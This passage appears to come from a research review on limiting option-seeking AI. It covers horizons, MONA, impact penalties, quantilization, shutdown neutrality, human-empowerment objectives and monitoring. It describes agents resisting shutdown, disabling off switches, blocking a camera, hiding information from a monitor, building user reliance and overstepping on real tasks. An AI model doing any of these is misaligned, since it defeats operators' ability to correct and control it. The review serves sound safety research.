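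Ordinary performance scores don't reveal when an agent loses a user's rule during compaction. The agent still completes the task because it can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but it can't recover a rule that the user stated only in conversation. Salle and colleagues found that compacting earlier and more often barely changed the scores of the two models with the largest context windows.

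### How much a low rate is worth

The low rates in *Instrumental Choices* and *SysAdmin* are good evidence against a strong, general drive for options in the agents tested. Such a drive should have shown up when a useless shortcut was freely available, but it didn't. Comparisons between versions of a task are more trustworthy than the rates, because the same models did the same jobs with one thing changed.

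An agent that takes no shortcuts in testing may still take them occasionally. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each went 168 runs without a shortcut, but a model that took one in every 60 runs on average would have about a 6% chance of the same result. Rare failures also become likely over many tasks. An agent that oversteps in one task out of 200 has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tasks, and a company running thousands of tasks a day would see it daily.

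The rate also depends on the mix of situations, which the researchers chose. *Instrumental Choices* blocked the official route in one version in eight. If the official route were blocked in half of an agent's real tasks and the other half resembled the baseline, the same behaviour would produce shortcuts in nearly 10% of tasks. Nobody knows how often the official route is blocked in a given workplace, but permissions expire and approvals arrive late in most workplaces.

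Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that the agent had recognised a test in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, and in one of those the agent still took the shortcut. Transcripts don't show what a model noticed but didn't write down, and visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models think.

The tests were also short, with no live users and no consequences outside a simulated computer. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) describes a real, harmful case in which OpenAI's agents autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI investigated and announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring.

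## Bounds built into the objective

Sandboxes and permissions restrict a system that would score higher without them. A designer can instead change the objective so that the system has less to gain from escaping control. Researchers have proposed four main ways to do this: shorten the time over which the system counts consequences, penalize it for its impact on the world, stop it from choosing the most extreme plan, or make it neutral about how long it runs. Each removes only some of the system's reasons to resist an operator.

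### Short horizons

A system with a horizon of h steps ignores any constraint that affects only states further away than that. If the nearest state behind a gate is d steps away, locking the gate matters to the system only when:

d ≤ h

On the map of the pen, corridor and yard, an agent that looks only two steps ahead is therefore indifferent to the lock when it is at the near end of the corridor, three steps from the yard. Once it gets closer, it is no longer indifferent.

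The agent's own moves will lead it into this conflict. If it always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest score, it will leave the corridor entrance for the second cell, from which it can reach 18 cells in two steps. The short horizon still gives the operator time to lock the gate before the agent has a reason to resist. A short horizon doesn't help with an off switch, because the switch takes effect in one step and so falls within every horizon.

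A discount factor is a weaker bound than a fixed number of steps because it shrinks the weight of distant states without removing them. With γ = 0.5, the effective horizon is also two steps, but the yard still contributes 16 × 0.125 = 2 to the graded count of reachable states from the corridor entrance, which is 3.75 with the gate open. Locking the gate would reduce this agent's score by more than half.

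### Designs that stop caring when the episode ends

A horizon of three steps moves forward with the agent, while a deadline stays where it is. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, build a deadline into a theoretical design for a general-purpose AI. The computer sits in a sealed room with an operator, who sets tasks and gives rewards. Its work comes in episodes of m steps, and in each episode it maximises only the reward from that episode:

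return = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ

The AI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who has to open the door to leave the room. Opening the door ends the episode, so by then the AI has collected all the reward that counts. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 points a step for 100 steps, while seizing power outside would later earn 1 point a step for a million steps. An agent that adds up reward over its whole life would prefer to seize power. An agent that counts only reward from the current episode gets 80 points for honest work and nothing for anything that happens after the door opens.

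The agent has to learn that events in the outside world don't affect its reward. It might instead settle on a model that fits its experience equally well but in which they do. Cohen and colleagues penalise models that use more memory, and assume that any accurate model of this harmful kind needs more memory than the true one. On that assumption, they prove that a strong enough penalty makes it almost certain that the agent eventually plans with a harmless model. They have only informal arguments about the period before that happens. The design also needs far too much computation to run.

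Even in theory, the agent has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. It might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it is given reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. That works if the operator recognises the threat, but it means throwing away the episode's work.

A deadline would limit an option-seeker too. With the gate open, an agent at the corridor entrance can reach 19 cells if it has three steps left, three cells if it has two, and only its own cell if it has none. With no steps left, its score is 0 bits, the same as in the off state, so it loses nothing if the operator locks the gate or switches the agent off.

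### Short-horizon training with human approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a short horizon to training and let a human or AI overseer supply the foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to maximise present and later rewards together. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, teaches it to maximise only:

R(s, a) + A(s, a)

R is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to.

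Suppose an agent can jam a gate open, which loses it 1 point now but secures a reward of 10 points three steps later. Under ordinary training with γ = 0.9, jamming the gate is worth −1 + 0.9³ × 10 = 6.29 points. Under MONA, it is worth −1 plus whatever approval it receives, so the agent learns to do it only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it still has an incentive to influence the approval.

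Researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

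In another setting, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewrite alone. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer in the data, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewrite, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English teacher than for a Welsh one. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

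In the third setting, the agent's behavior comes closest to resisting an operator. An agent on a small grid earned 1 point for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the run as soon as it recorded a block going in. Agents that planned further ahead blocked the camera's view with one block and then got both that block and another into the hole, while the agent that planned only one step ahead did not block it. Blocking the camera scores higher if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, because the second block adds 1 point.

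MONA does not prevent misbehaviour that takes a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the expected tests and prints their answers. It also fails if approval depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions a frozen model made from each rewrite, the hidden signals came back. MONA only removes an incentive that training would otherwise provide, so a model may still act on goals it picked up elsewhere.

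MONA's drawback is that an agent won't learn good plans that its overseer can't follow. In a 2016 match, AlphaGo played a winning move that experts at first took for a blunder, and an overseer probably wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and fix most of those systems' misbehaviour.

### Impact penalties

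An impact penalty leaves the horizon alone and charges the system for changing what can be achieved in its world:

objective = task reward − β × impact

The weight β sets how much the impact counts. The simplest measure of impact is whether the agent can still return to its starting state. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that this measure penalizes breaking an egg as much as setting the kitchen on fire, so once a recipe requires a broken egg, the agent has no further reason to avoid the fire.

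Relative reachability, an earlier measure from the same group, compares the agent's situation with a baseline, usually what would have happened if it had done nothing. If moves always succeed, the charge for each state is:

max(0, γᵇ − γⁿ)

Here n is the number of steps to that state from the agent's current situation, and b is the number from the baseline. An unreachable state counts as 0. The penalty is positive only when the agent has made a state harder to reach, so gaining options adds no penalty.

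Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, charges for gains as well as losses. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and adds up this difference over all of them:

|Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

Q(s, a) is the return the agent could get on an auxiliary goal after taking action a in state s, and "nothing" means doing nothing for one step.

Suppose an agent on the last corridor cell has a key to the locked gate and will lose it at the next step. Unlocking the gate brings 16 yard cells within one step. With γ = 0.9, the relative reachability penalty is max(0, 0 − 0.9) = 0 for each of them. If the auxiliary goals are to reach each cell on the map, the attainable utility preservation penalty is 0.9 for each, or 14.4 in total. The penalty is the same whether the operator gave the agent the key or the agent stole it. If delivering a parcel to the yard is worth 20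 points, the agent will deliver it only if β is below about 1.4.

The penalty for an action nearly disappears if the agent could take the same action one step later. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) gives an example in which the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per step, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. With γ = 0.99, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100 points. Doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 99, so the penalty is 1, although the agent would lose all 100 points if it were shut down. One remedy is to use a model of the world to look further ahead and compare the outcome where the agent has disabled the switch with the one where it has kept doing nothing and is off.

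In Turner's experiments, the method produced cautious behaviour on toy maps and in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, without reducing performance on the task. But Turner does not present it as a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

### Future tasks and interference

Krakovna and colleagues start from the reason people mind side effects, which is that they may want something else done afterwards. Their agent earns a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks:

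bonus = β × D × average over future tasks of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the task would take, and D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. For example, an agent that breaks a vase loses the part of the bonus that came from being able to put flowers in it.

Each future task is to reach a particular state, so the bonus is a graded count of reachable states. The bonus is meant to make the agent careful, but it makes the agent seek options. If a person is eating a meal, tasks that involve the food are about to become impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. Likewise, if an operator is about to lock the gate, the agent gains by preventing it. On the last corridor cell with γ = 0.9, the count is 1 + 16 × 0.9 = 15.4 if the agent jams the lock and 1 if it doesn't.

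To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. A future task counts toward the bonus only as much as it would for whichever agent is further from completing it. If the operator was going to lock the gate, the reference agent can't reach the yard, so the real agent gets no bonus for jamming the lock. The researchers prove that, in a world without chance, no policy earns a larger bonus than the default. In their small test worlds, the corrected agent avoided both side effects and interference.

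The comparison has to run from the start because some side effects are delayed. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the comparison restarted at each step, the broken vase would be the default once the door was open, and the agent would have no reason to close the door. In a comparison from the start, the reference agent never opened the door, so its vase is intact, and the real agent loses bonus if it lets the vase break.

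But the same rule gives an agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose the operator decides to lock the gate because the agent has misbehaved. The reference agent did nothing wrong and still has an open gate, so the real agent loses some of its bonus if the gate locks and gains by jamming it. A comparison that restarted at each step would treat the lock as the default and remove this incentive, but it would also give the agent no reason to protect the vase from the wind.

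### Quantilization

Plans with extreme scores often exploit something that the designer did not foresee. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, avoids them by keeping the system close to ordinary behaviour. The designer starts with a distribution p of ordinary plans, such as those that human employees follow. The system ranks the plans by score, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those at random:

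chance of a plan = p(plan)/q if it is in the best fraction, and 0 otherwise

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. As long as harm is never negative, it follows that:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour.

Suppose employees follow 1,000 equally common plans. One is to jam a gate open, which does 50 units of damage and leaves more options than any other plan. An employee does 0.05 units of damage on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it jams the gate 1% of the time and does 0.5 units of damage on average, while a maximiser jams the gate every time and does 50.

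If the plans' option scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10 bits, the quantilizer averages 9.5 bits, so the bound lowers its score by only 0.5 bits from the maximum. The loss is much larger if one rare plan is far better than the rest, as in a search for a new drug.

The guarantee depends on ordinary behaviour being safe. If one employee plan in 20 does serious harm, a bound of ten times that rate allows the system to do serious harm half the time. For a job that no human has done, there may be no ordinary behaviour to start from. The guarantee also weakens if the system quantilizes each decision separately, because three decisions in a row can multiply the expected harm by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The designer should therefore have the system quantilize whole plans. Even then, a system with a 1% chance of jamming the gate in each plan has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 plans.

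### Neutrality about running time

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) tries to make agents neutral about when they are shut down, without assuming that the rest of their objective is safe. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent prefers some lives to others of the same length but has no preference between lives of different lengths.

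Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two lives picks between them at random. A POST agent does this when the lives differ in length, and continues to do so however much one of them improves. People's preferences can have smaller gaps of this kind. Someone may pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Thornley's earlier theorems about the difficulty of shutdown assume that an agent has no such gaps, so they don't apply to a POST agent.

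With some further conditions that Thornley expects capable agents to meet, a POST agent will rank an option X by:

Σ u(X | l)

The sum is over the possible running times l, and u(X | l) is the expected value of X if the agent runs for that long. Unlike an ordinary agent, a POST agent doesn't multiply each term by the probability of that running time, so it behaves as if it could not affect those probabilities.

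In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can resist shutdown at a cost of one paperclip.

| | Stops after one step | Stops after two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and only 1.2 from allowing shutdown. A POST agent compares the two actions separately for each running time. Resisting yields fewer paperclips in both cases, so the agent allows shutdown. It doesn't pick at random here, because both actions leave some chance of each running time.

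The argument requires that resisting shutdown use up something the agent could put toward its goal. Thornley expects this to hold almost always, since resisting takes time and energy. One exception is an agent that happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the off button. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

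Neutrality also makes an agent reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 by honest work, with a 99% chance of staying on and earning another $100, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down before it can earn the other $100. Working brings in $100 on average and stealing $3. But for any given running time, stealing brings in $1 more than working, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that the operator can at least shut the agent down and retrain it to value honesty.

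A subtler problem is that an agent can gain by arranging in advance to resist shutdown if it receives good news and allow shutdown otherwise, since this raises the average value of its longer runs. Thornley argues that requiring the agent to use a lot of resources to make such arrangements would usually deter it.

Thornley counts only a particular signal as shutdown, so that a neutral robot will still avoid getting hit by a car. This definition would also give the robot a reason to stop an operator from cutting its power without sending the signal.

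### What trained agents have shown

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to be neutral by having them repeat the same small task many times. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button that delayed shutdown. On attempt number i, a coin of value c earned:

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant below 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this running time, k is the number of running times available, and m is the most it could collect in that time. With λ = 0.9 and two running times, the multiplier on the third attempt is 1.11 if the agent has not yet chosen this running time, 1 if it has chosen it once, and 0.9 if twice. The agent can't remember its earlier attempts, so it can vary its choice only by picking at random.

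The team tested the agents on grids they had not seen, and gave a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, a written version of the task. Usefulness is the share of available coins that an agent collects, given its running time. A neutrality of 1 means that the agent chooses between two running times at random, with equal probability.

| | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, neutral training | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, neutral training |
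|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agents, PPO algorithm | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Grid agents, A2C algorithm | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

Neutral training made the grid agents more useful on new grids, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorising the training grids.

A further test, more relevant to control, used 100 prompts in which the language model could either influence a human overseer, which would reduce oversight but bring more reward on average, or leave the overseer alone and earn more reward for any given running time. The model with ordinary training influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the neutral model 47%. This is a large improvement, but Thornley's theory predicts 0%. A rate close to half suggests that the neutral model had learned to pick at random between the options rather than to ignore the probability of shutdown.

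Thorstad objects that neutrality carries a high "safety tax", because the definition of usefulness ignores what an agent loses by choosing a short run. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run one worth 4, an ordinary agent collects 4, while a neutral agent chooses at random and averages 3. If the long run offers 100, the neutral agent averages 51. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. Thornley expects the random choices to disappear outside training, where every action leaves some chance of each running time. But the agent that steals $2 and loses $100 makes the same mistake even outside training.

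### Adding a bound to an option-seeking objective

Some of these bounds can be combined with an objective of having more options, while others cancel it.

| Bound | Does the system still seek options? | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Yes, among nearby states | Plans longer than the horizon |
| Deadline | Yes, until the episode ends | Projects that run over several episodes |
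| One-step training with approval | Only if the reward itself looks ahead | Good plans that the overseer can't follow |
| Relative reachability, or future tasks with a reference agent | Yes, because gains are free | Some tasks that need irreversible changes |
| Attainable utility preservation | Not if the charge exceeds the gain | Some tasks that need new access |
| Quantilization | Yes, within ordinary behaviour | Exceptionally good plans |
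| Neutrality about running time | Yes, but not by prolonging its run | Care to avoid an early shutdown |

Training an agent to maximize only its next reward does little to restrain it if that reward already measures its options. Salge and colleagues' block-building agent looked only for the best next state, but it still built a bridge across lava because each state's score measured the agent's options over the following 15 steps. To restrain such an agent, the designer would have to replace that score with an overseer's approval, and the agent would then no longer seek options for their own sake.

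A penalty for gained options works directly against the objective. If both use empowerment, no value of the penalty weight β makes the agent seek options in moderation. For example, opening the gate from the last corridor cell raises the agent's score by 4.09 bits before the penalty. If β is 0.5, the agent still gains about 2 bits, so it opens the gate. If β is 2, it would lose 4.09 bits, so it leaves the gate shut and avoids everything else that would add to its options.

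Neutrality can remove an option-seeker's incentive to disable its off switch if the designer scores its options separately for each running time. In the yard, a switch that the operator uses 10% of the time lowers ordinary empowerment from 4 bits to 3.6. If the score covers only the cases in which the agent keeps running, it is 4 bits with or without the switch, so the agent gains nothing by disabling the switch. A locked gate still lowers the score for every running time long enough for the agent to reach the yard, so the agent will resist the lock. The operator could get around this by switching the agent off, locking the gate and restarting the agent.

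## Making human freedom of action the objective

The formula for empowerment works for any agent, so a designer can apply it to a person instead of a machine. An AI scored on people's options would open doors for them, stay out of their way and protect them from injury, because an injured person can do less. It would also have a reason to leave people an off switch, since being able to turn the AI off is another option. But if the AI helps people do more, it also has a reason to keep running, which can conflict with its reason to leave them the switch.

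### A replacement for Asimov's laws

The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories must protect people from harm, obey orders and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Many of the stories are about loopholes in these laws, and real robots would also have to interpret vague words such as "harm". *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes replacing each law with a quantity measured in bits.

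- **Human empowerment**, the information a person's actions can send to that person's own later observations, replaces the duty to protect people.
- **Human-to-robot transfer empowerment**, the information a person's actions can send to the robot's later observations, replaces obedience.
- **Robot empowerment** replaces self-preservation.

The robot can then choose its actions by a weighted sum of these quantities. In one simulation, a laser bars a person's way but can't hurt the robot. Once the person is close enough to walk through, human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, blocking it. Human empowerment is low when the robot is right beside the person, because the robot gets in the way.

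Transfer empowerment gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can influence it. Transfer empowerment also rises if the robot always reacts to a given gesture in the same way, so a person could learn to direct the robot by gestures, though this is much less than following spoken orders.

The parts of the weighted sum can favor opposite behavior when a person can switch the robot off. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a certain distance. Its own empowerment drops to zero there, which gives it a reason to keep away. Transfer empowerment is highest just outside that distance, because the person can stop the robot by stepping forward. Salge and Polani observe that if one agent fully controls something shared, such as the robot's position, the other has no control over it. Whether the robot approaches or avoids people who can stop it therefore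 depends on the weights.

Much also depends on the machine's model of people, as a companion character in a computer game showed. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Salge recalls that the companion was "very afraid" of the player it was supposed to help. Its model assumed that the player acted at random and might shoot it at any moment, so it stayed out of the line of fire. The researchers fixed this by adding a "trust assumption" that the player would never do anything to remove the companion's empowerment. For a machine with an operator, this amounts to assuming that nobody will switch it off, which removes a reason to resist only for as long as the machine keeps that assumption.

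The companion also sometimes shot the player. With ten health points, the player could lose eight or nine without losing any options over the next few steps, so the companion's objective did not penalize the damage. The researchers made lost health reduce the player's abilities, and gave the player's empowerment slightly more weight than the companion's own.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

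Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, keep the idea of empowering people but replace the channel capacity. They object that it is hard to compute, leaves out goals and ignores people's mistakes. Their measure starts with a wide set of goals that a person might have, each of which is a set of states the person might want to reach:

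power = log₂ Σ (chance of attaining the goal)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals. The chance is the robot's estimate of how likely the person would be to attain each goal if they pursued it, given what the robot and other people will do. The robot doesn't try to find out which goal the person has. The exponent ζ is above 1, usually 2, to give more weight to goals the person can attain reliably.

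Suppose a person can choose between two certain outcomes. Each outcome is attainable with a chance of 1, so the sum is 2 and the person has 1 bit of power. If the person instead chooses between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in total, each outcome is attainable with a chance of 1/2. The sum is then 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives 0 bits. Ordinary empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

Mistakes matter most when there are many options. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. With 19 options, they get what they want 53% of the time and have 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, they succeed only 17% of the time, and their power falls to 1.5 bits. To maximise this power, the robot would offer about 19 options, while one that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could.

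The robot also assumes that people expect the worst from any action it hasn't ruled out. This gives it a reason to label its buttons and commit to responding to commands in a fixed way, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

### Sharing power between people and over time

When several people are involved, the robot's score at each moment is:

score = −(Σ 1/X^ξ)^η

X is a person's effective number of goals, or 2 raised to their number of bits, and the sum runs over people. The exponent ξ sets how strongly the score favours people with the least power. With ξ = 1, raising someone from one goal to two lowers the sum by 0.5, while raising someone from 100 to 200 lowers it by 0.005. The robot adds up discounted scores over time, and η is above 1 so that the robot favours steady power over large swings.

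Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. No gain to one other person who already has at least two options can make up for its loss, but gains to several people can. For three people with two options each, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. The robot would take away one person's choice to give the other two five options each, because the sum would fall to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar formula from axioms and prove how the protection depends on ξ. To protect one person's last choice against gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20.

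The robot doesn't always take the action with the best score. The chance of each action is proportional to:

(−Q)^−β

Q, the long-term score the robot expects after the action, is always negative. With β = 5, the value used in the experiment, an action with half the −Q of another is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham made the maximisation soft because their measure may miss subtle aspects of power, which a strict maximiser might push to extremes. Soft maximisation is also dangerous, because a robot choosing between those two actions would pick the worse one once in 33 times. Heitzig and Potham point out that if one of the available switches destroyed the world, the robot would have some chance of flipping it.

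Researchers tested the objective in a small grid world with a robot and one simulated person stuck behind a locked door. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the doorway. Nobody had rewarded it for any of these steps, so the objective can produce useful help from a machine that doesn't know what the person wants. But the experiment used only one map and didn't include a conflict between people or an off switch.

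### People who want fewer options

Some people want to give up options. A gambler may ask to be barred from a casino, and a monk may give away everything he owns. A far-sighted AI with this objective might help the gambler, because his losses would leave him with fewer options later, but it would count the monk's vow only as a reduction in his freedom of action.

Heitzig and Potham consider the extreme case of a pill that puts whoever takes it into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives a person one more option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If the person can otherwise attain 100 goals and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if it estimates that the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million per step.

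Many people would approve of that result for a coma pill. But the same reasoning counts against any choice that permanently closes off most others, and a robot that never asks what someone wants can't tell despair from a considered decision. The 2026 paper suggests a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those goals more weight. That would help the monk but would bring back the risk that the robot misjudges what people want.

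### Help at a bystander's expense

An AI assistant usually serves one person among many. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander on 400 random five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often these assistants left the bystander with less empowerment, measured over three steps, than an assistant that acted at random.

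| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Neither objective gave any weight to the bystander. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only for the assistants that could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and blocks them. An assistant that maximises empowerment already expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less to gain from blocking those movements.

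The rates depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant did not move the box. This counted as taking away control because a random assistant would sometimes have moved it. It would not have counted if the comparison had been with an assistant that did nothing.

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In tests on 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment, this joint objective raised it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user did significantly worse at reaching goals. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment, and the assistant has to know what every bystander is able to do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

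### Pause buttons and indispensable machines

The 2026 paper contains no experiments, but it predicts how its robot would treat people's attempts to direct or stop it. The robot asks for confirmation before carrying out an important command, in case the person gave it by mistake. For a patient person who errs 10% of the time, it asks once. The 2025 version asked twice, because its formula ignored the delay when the first attempt succeeded. The robot eventually obeys, since a command it never carried out would not give the person a real choice.

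The robot is less deferential about shutdown. In the model, it can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each working button gives the person another option, but the person can do less while the robot is off. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot will usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working, unless it expects people to pause it too often or to lose too much while it is paused.

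Their formulas show how much the second condition matters. Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help, the discount factor is 0.99, and the robot considers only whether to leave the pause button working.

| Goals the person can attain without the robot | Most time paused that the robot will accept |
|---|---|
| 90 | 9% |
| 50 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

The more people depend on the robot, the less it lets them pause it. In the first case, with pauses expected 1% of the time, the robot would leave the destroy button working only if it expected the chance of someone pressing the button to be below about 1 in 1,200 per step.

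The objective also gives the robot little reason to keep people independent. Their ability to manage without help affects its score only if it expects to be switched off, and it can make that unlikely by disabling the buttons. It could improve its score by replacing a skill people have with a slightly better service. Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot plan as if, at each step, it had a small chance of breaking down or starting to work against people. It would then have a reason to teach people to manage alone, which should also make it more likely to accept being paused.

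Heitzig and Potham argue that it is unclear whether refusing shutdown is undesirable, because the robot refuses only when doing so increases human power overall. But the robot judges this using its own measure of human power and its own model of the world, and an operator most needs the off switch when one of those is wrong. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model, and they call for independent testing of the whole approach.

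### Losing control through advice

People can become dependent on a machine that does nothing but talk. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an AI's advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise acts on their own plan. After each message, the fraction becomes:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The AI maximises the person's approval, and people who rely on the AI more are assumed to approve of it more.

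In Oberman's numerical example, reliance doesn't fade and the discount factor is 0.95. A message that builds reliance reduces the approval the AI receives now by 0.1 points. If the person starts with no reliance, the message raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, opening with such a message adds 0.097 points over the next 14 rounds after discounting, less than the 0.1 lost. In a session of 16 rounds it adds 0.102, so the AI starts to build reliance. If the relationship has no end, the AI continues until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, it continues to about 90%.

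Checking at launch that the AI has little influence doesn't prevent any of this, because its influence grows afterwards. A cap on ε limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but may leave the AI with a reason to build the person's reliance on it up to the cap. Erasing the AI's influence every 15 rounds removes that reason. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed.

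The model is deliberately simple, and its numbers are illustrative. In the model, the person either follows the AI's recommendation or ignores it, whereas real people often use advice to improve their own plans.

Oberman's AI seeks approval rather than human power, but the model illustrates why power is hard to measure. Oberman defines a person's power as what they could secure no matter what the AI told them, and proves that relying more on the AI never increases this power, provided that the AI can recommend anything the person could do alone. Heitzig and Potham instead measure what people can attain given how the robot will actually behave. A driver who follows excellent directions without checking them has lost power by Oberman's definition but may have gained it by Heitzig and Potham's. An AI that maximised Heitzig and Potham's measure would therefore have a reason to encourage reliance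 whenever its judgement was better than the person's.

### The AI's own options become a means

An AI whose objective is to increase a person's options has no reason to value its own options for their own sake. Suppose a person is at the near end of the corridor in the small world, and the AI holds the key to the locked gate. Opening the gate would let the person into the yard, but the AI gains nothing from having access itself, so an operator could confine it to the pen once it had opened the gate. Until then, it has a reason to keep the key and avoid being switched off. If Salge and Polani's version gives the robot's own empowerment any weight, the robot still values its own options directly.

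An AI system that values its own options only as a means to increase human freedom of action can still accumulate them. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that nobody can use would delay opening the next box. It ends up with more power than the person it serves, but it uses its own switches only to reach the next box.

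The 2026 paper calls it debatable whether an AI's growing power is a problem if people's power is growing as well. It is a problem for an operator, because the robot could use the switches it has kept against people if its model has a fault or its objective changes. A parcel robot needs its options only until it has delivered the parcel, but an AI that empowers people can nearly always find another gate to open for someone, so it may always have a reason to hold keys and keep running.

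## Monitoring and outside limits

An operator can count the access keys a system holds, whatever the system's objective. Monitoring and outside limits still work when the designer has chosen the wrong objective, so they can catch mistakes that limits written into the objective miss. But someone has to know how much access a task needs, and the outside limits have to stay in place as the system changes.

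### What to watch

The warning sign in an option-seeking system is access that grows beyond what its task needs. Suppose an agent on the last corridor cell of the small map has the job of waiting there for a parcel. If it unlocks the gate, it can reach 17 cells in one step instead of one, so its empowerment rises by 4.09 bits, and none of that helps with the job. If its job is to carry the parcel into the yard, unlocking the gate produces the same rise but is a necessary part of the work. The operator therefore needs a comparison:

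excess = log₂(states the agent can reach) − log₂(states it could reach with only the access its task needs)

The excess is 4.09 bits for the agent that should be waiting and zero for the one making a delivery.

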